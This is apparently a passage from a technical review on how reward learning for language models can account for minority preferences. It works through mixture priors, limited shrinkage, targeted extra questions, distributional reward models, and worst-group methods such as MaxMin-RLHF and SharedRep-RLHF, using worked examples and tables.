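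*PAFO* (2026) proposes a finer measure, the support rate, which is how often other users agree with a person's preferences, averaged over that person's comparisons. The paper treats the 15% of users with the lowest support rates as the minority. Every dataset therefore has a minority, but in a population that mostly agrees, those users may hardly differ from anyone else. Reporting accuracy at every level of support would remove the need for a cutoff.

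### Allowing for groups

Shrinkage did so badly in the example about detail partly because it treated the population as a bell curve. A mixture prior allows for distinct groups. If the prior puts 90% of users at a weight of +1 and 10% at −1, the system can calculate the probability that a new user belongs to each group.

Four observations averaging −1 are about 7.4 times as likely to come from a minority user as from a majority user. But majority users outnumber minority users nine to one, so the odds that this user is in the minority are 7.4 to 9, or a 45% chance. The best estimate of their weight is +0.10. It falls to −0.15 after five such observations and to −0.82 after nine. The bell curve's estimate after nine is −0.01.

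Real averages vary, so the table shows how often each method would get the sign of a user's weight right, as a percentage.

| Method | Minority, 4 observations | Majority, 4 observations | Minority, 16 observations | Majority, 16 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for everyone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Separate estimates | 84 | 84 | 98 | 98 |
| Shrinkage with a bell curve | 11 | Over 99 | 81 | Over 99 |
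| Shrinkage with a limit | 50 | 98 | 84 | Over 99 |
| Two-group prior | 46 | 98 | 93 | 99 |

After four observations, the two-group prior is right for 93% of all users, compared with 91% for the bell curve and 84% for separate estimates. It is much more accurate than the bell curve for minority users and only slightly less accurate for majority users. But separate estimates are still the most accurate for minority users, because any prior that reflects the population means more evidence is needed to show that someone is unusual.

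A developer would have to discover the groups from data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) does this by alternating between two steps. The first step calculates the probability that each person belongs to each group, as in the example above. The second retrains a language model for each group, weighting each person's choices by their probability of belonging to that group.

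They also prove that, if rewards are weighted sums of features, asking each person to choose between two answers only once can't reveal how preferences are distributed, however many people take part. For example, if half the population had a weight of +2 on length and half had −2, the population would split evenly on every pair of answers, as it would if nobody cared about length.

A choice among three answers can distinguish a population that doesn't care about length from one that is divided over it. Suppose the answers score −1, 0 and 1 for length. People who didn't care would choose the middle one a third of the time, while the divided population would choose it 12% of the time. The bound in Barreto and colleagues' work favours collecting one comparison from each of many raters. If each rater chooses between only two answers, the comparisons can't reveal the differences that a user component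 needs to learn, which limits how far developers can follow the bound.

Developers can also collect more than one comparison from each person. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same user lets developers approximately correct toward the average reward. They also consider having every type of user judge each pair of answers. Developers can then learn the best single policy without a separate reward model, but the method uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can use the rest.

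Finding small groups remains difficult. When Aouad and colleagues sorted users into two groups, they estimated the average preference better than by pooling everyone, but results got worse with three or five groups. They suggest that splitting the data left too little for each group, or that the procedure settled on a poor solution. Any grouping does little for a person whose combination of preferences is unique.

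### Limiting the pull and asking more questions

Efron and Morris's method limits how far an estimate can move from a player's own record, and the developer doesn't need to know about any groups to use it. In the table's version, shrinkage can move an estimate by at most one standard error, which is 1 after four observations. This raises the chance that a minority member's estimate has the right sign from 11% to 50%, slightly higher than with the two-group prior. Overall accuracy is also about 93%.

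The limit matters more for people further from the average. For someone with a true weight of −3, ordinary shrinkage after four observations has an expected squared error of nearly 8. With the limit, nobody's expected squared error can exceed 2, which is twice that of a separate estimate. Of the remedies that use only the data a system already has, the limit seems the best default when developers don't know what kinds of minority their users include. After 16 observations, though, it helps minority users less than a correct two-group prior does.

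A system can also ask more questions of users who seem unusual. Suppose it collects four observations from everyone and then twelve more from those whose average is negative. The second round would include 84% of minority users and 16% of majority users, or about 23% of all users. If the system then applied the two-group prior, it would get the sign right for about 80% of the minority instead of 46%. This requires an average of 2.7 extra observations per user, compared with 12 if it asked everyone.

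The burden would fall mainly on minority users, who would have to answer more questions to get the same service. The system could ask fewer questions by choosing ones that separate the likely groups, for example by having users choose between a long answer and a short one. It should also tell users why it is asking, since some may want to state their preferences directly.

The system needs to know where people disagree before it can ask useful questions. To find these disagreements, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness data, 77%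 when it learned only from the harmlessness data, and 53% when it learned from both. The drop correctly indicated that something unrecorded was affecting the raters' choices.

They also ranked answers by the low end of each distribution, which penalizes answers that some raters would score very badly. With this ranking, another version of the method preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 13% of the time in tests designed to provoke harmful answers, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. A similar rule could protect minority users from answers they would strongly dislike, but it would also let a small group with extreme views block answers that suit everyone else.

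### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF is meant for a system that gives everyone the same language model. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each training step, it finds the group that is worst off and updates the language model to increase that group's reward.

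GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model, using each group's preferences. For one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A single reward model trained on ten times as many users from the first group won 55% and 45%. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on equal numbers of users from each group, and a single reward model trained on equal numbers won 56% and 52%. Nearly half of the 15-point gain for the second group could therefore come from balanced data. The test also used only 50 prompts, too few to measure differences of a few points reliably.

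Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't determine which group is worst off. Suppose answer X is worth 2 to one group and 0 to another, while answer Y is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. Adding 5 to all of the second group's rewards wouldn't change anyone's choices, but it would make the first group worst off under either answer, so the rule would select X. Adding 5 to the first group's rewards instead would make it select Y.

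Chidambaram and colleagues instead use regret, the amount each group loses compared with the best model for that group. The added constant cancels out. The second group loses 1 under X and the first group loses 2 under Y, so minimizing the largest regret always selects X. This still requires comparing one group's losses with another's, and a group that chooses more consistently will appear to lose more.

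Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF also struggles when the worst-off group is rare. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's data, so a small group's model is unreliable, and prioritizing that group means optimizing for a poor estimate of what its members want. When they repeated an experiment with film reviews, the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

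Their alternative keeps the goal of helping the worst-off group but learns shared features from everyone, as in LoRe, and fits only the weights to each group. They tested it on film reviews, maths problems and single-turn dialogue. For film reviews, the majority wanted conciseness, while the minority wanted conciseness and, more strongly, positivity. For maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks under each method. Training on the groups' true rewards gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

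| Minority share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped the smallest minorities on both tasks, so borrowing from the population can protect minority preferences as well as erase them. On the maths task, separate reward models did slightly better once the minority reached 15%, as expected under partial pooling, because a larger group needs other people's data less. However, the maths results are erratic, as MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one.

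The review and maths experiments don't test whether shared features leave out what a minority cares about. They had only two groups and at least two features, so the features could represent both groups fully. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the developer already knows which group each rater belongs to. Neither method would protect a minority that nobody has identified and whose concern the features don't include.
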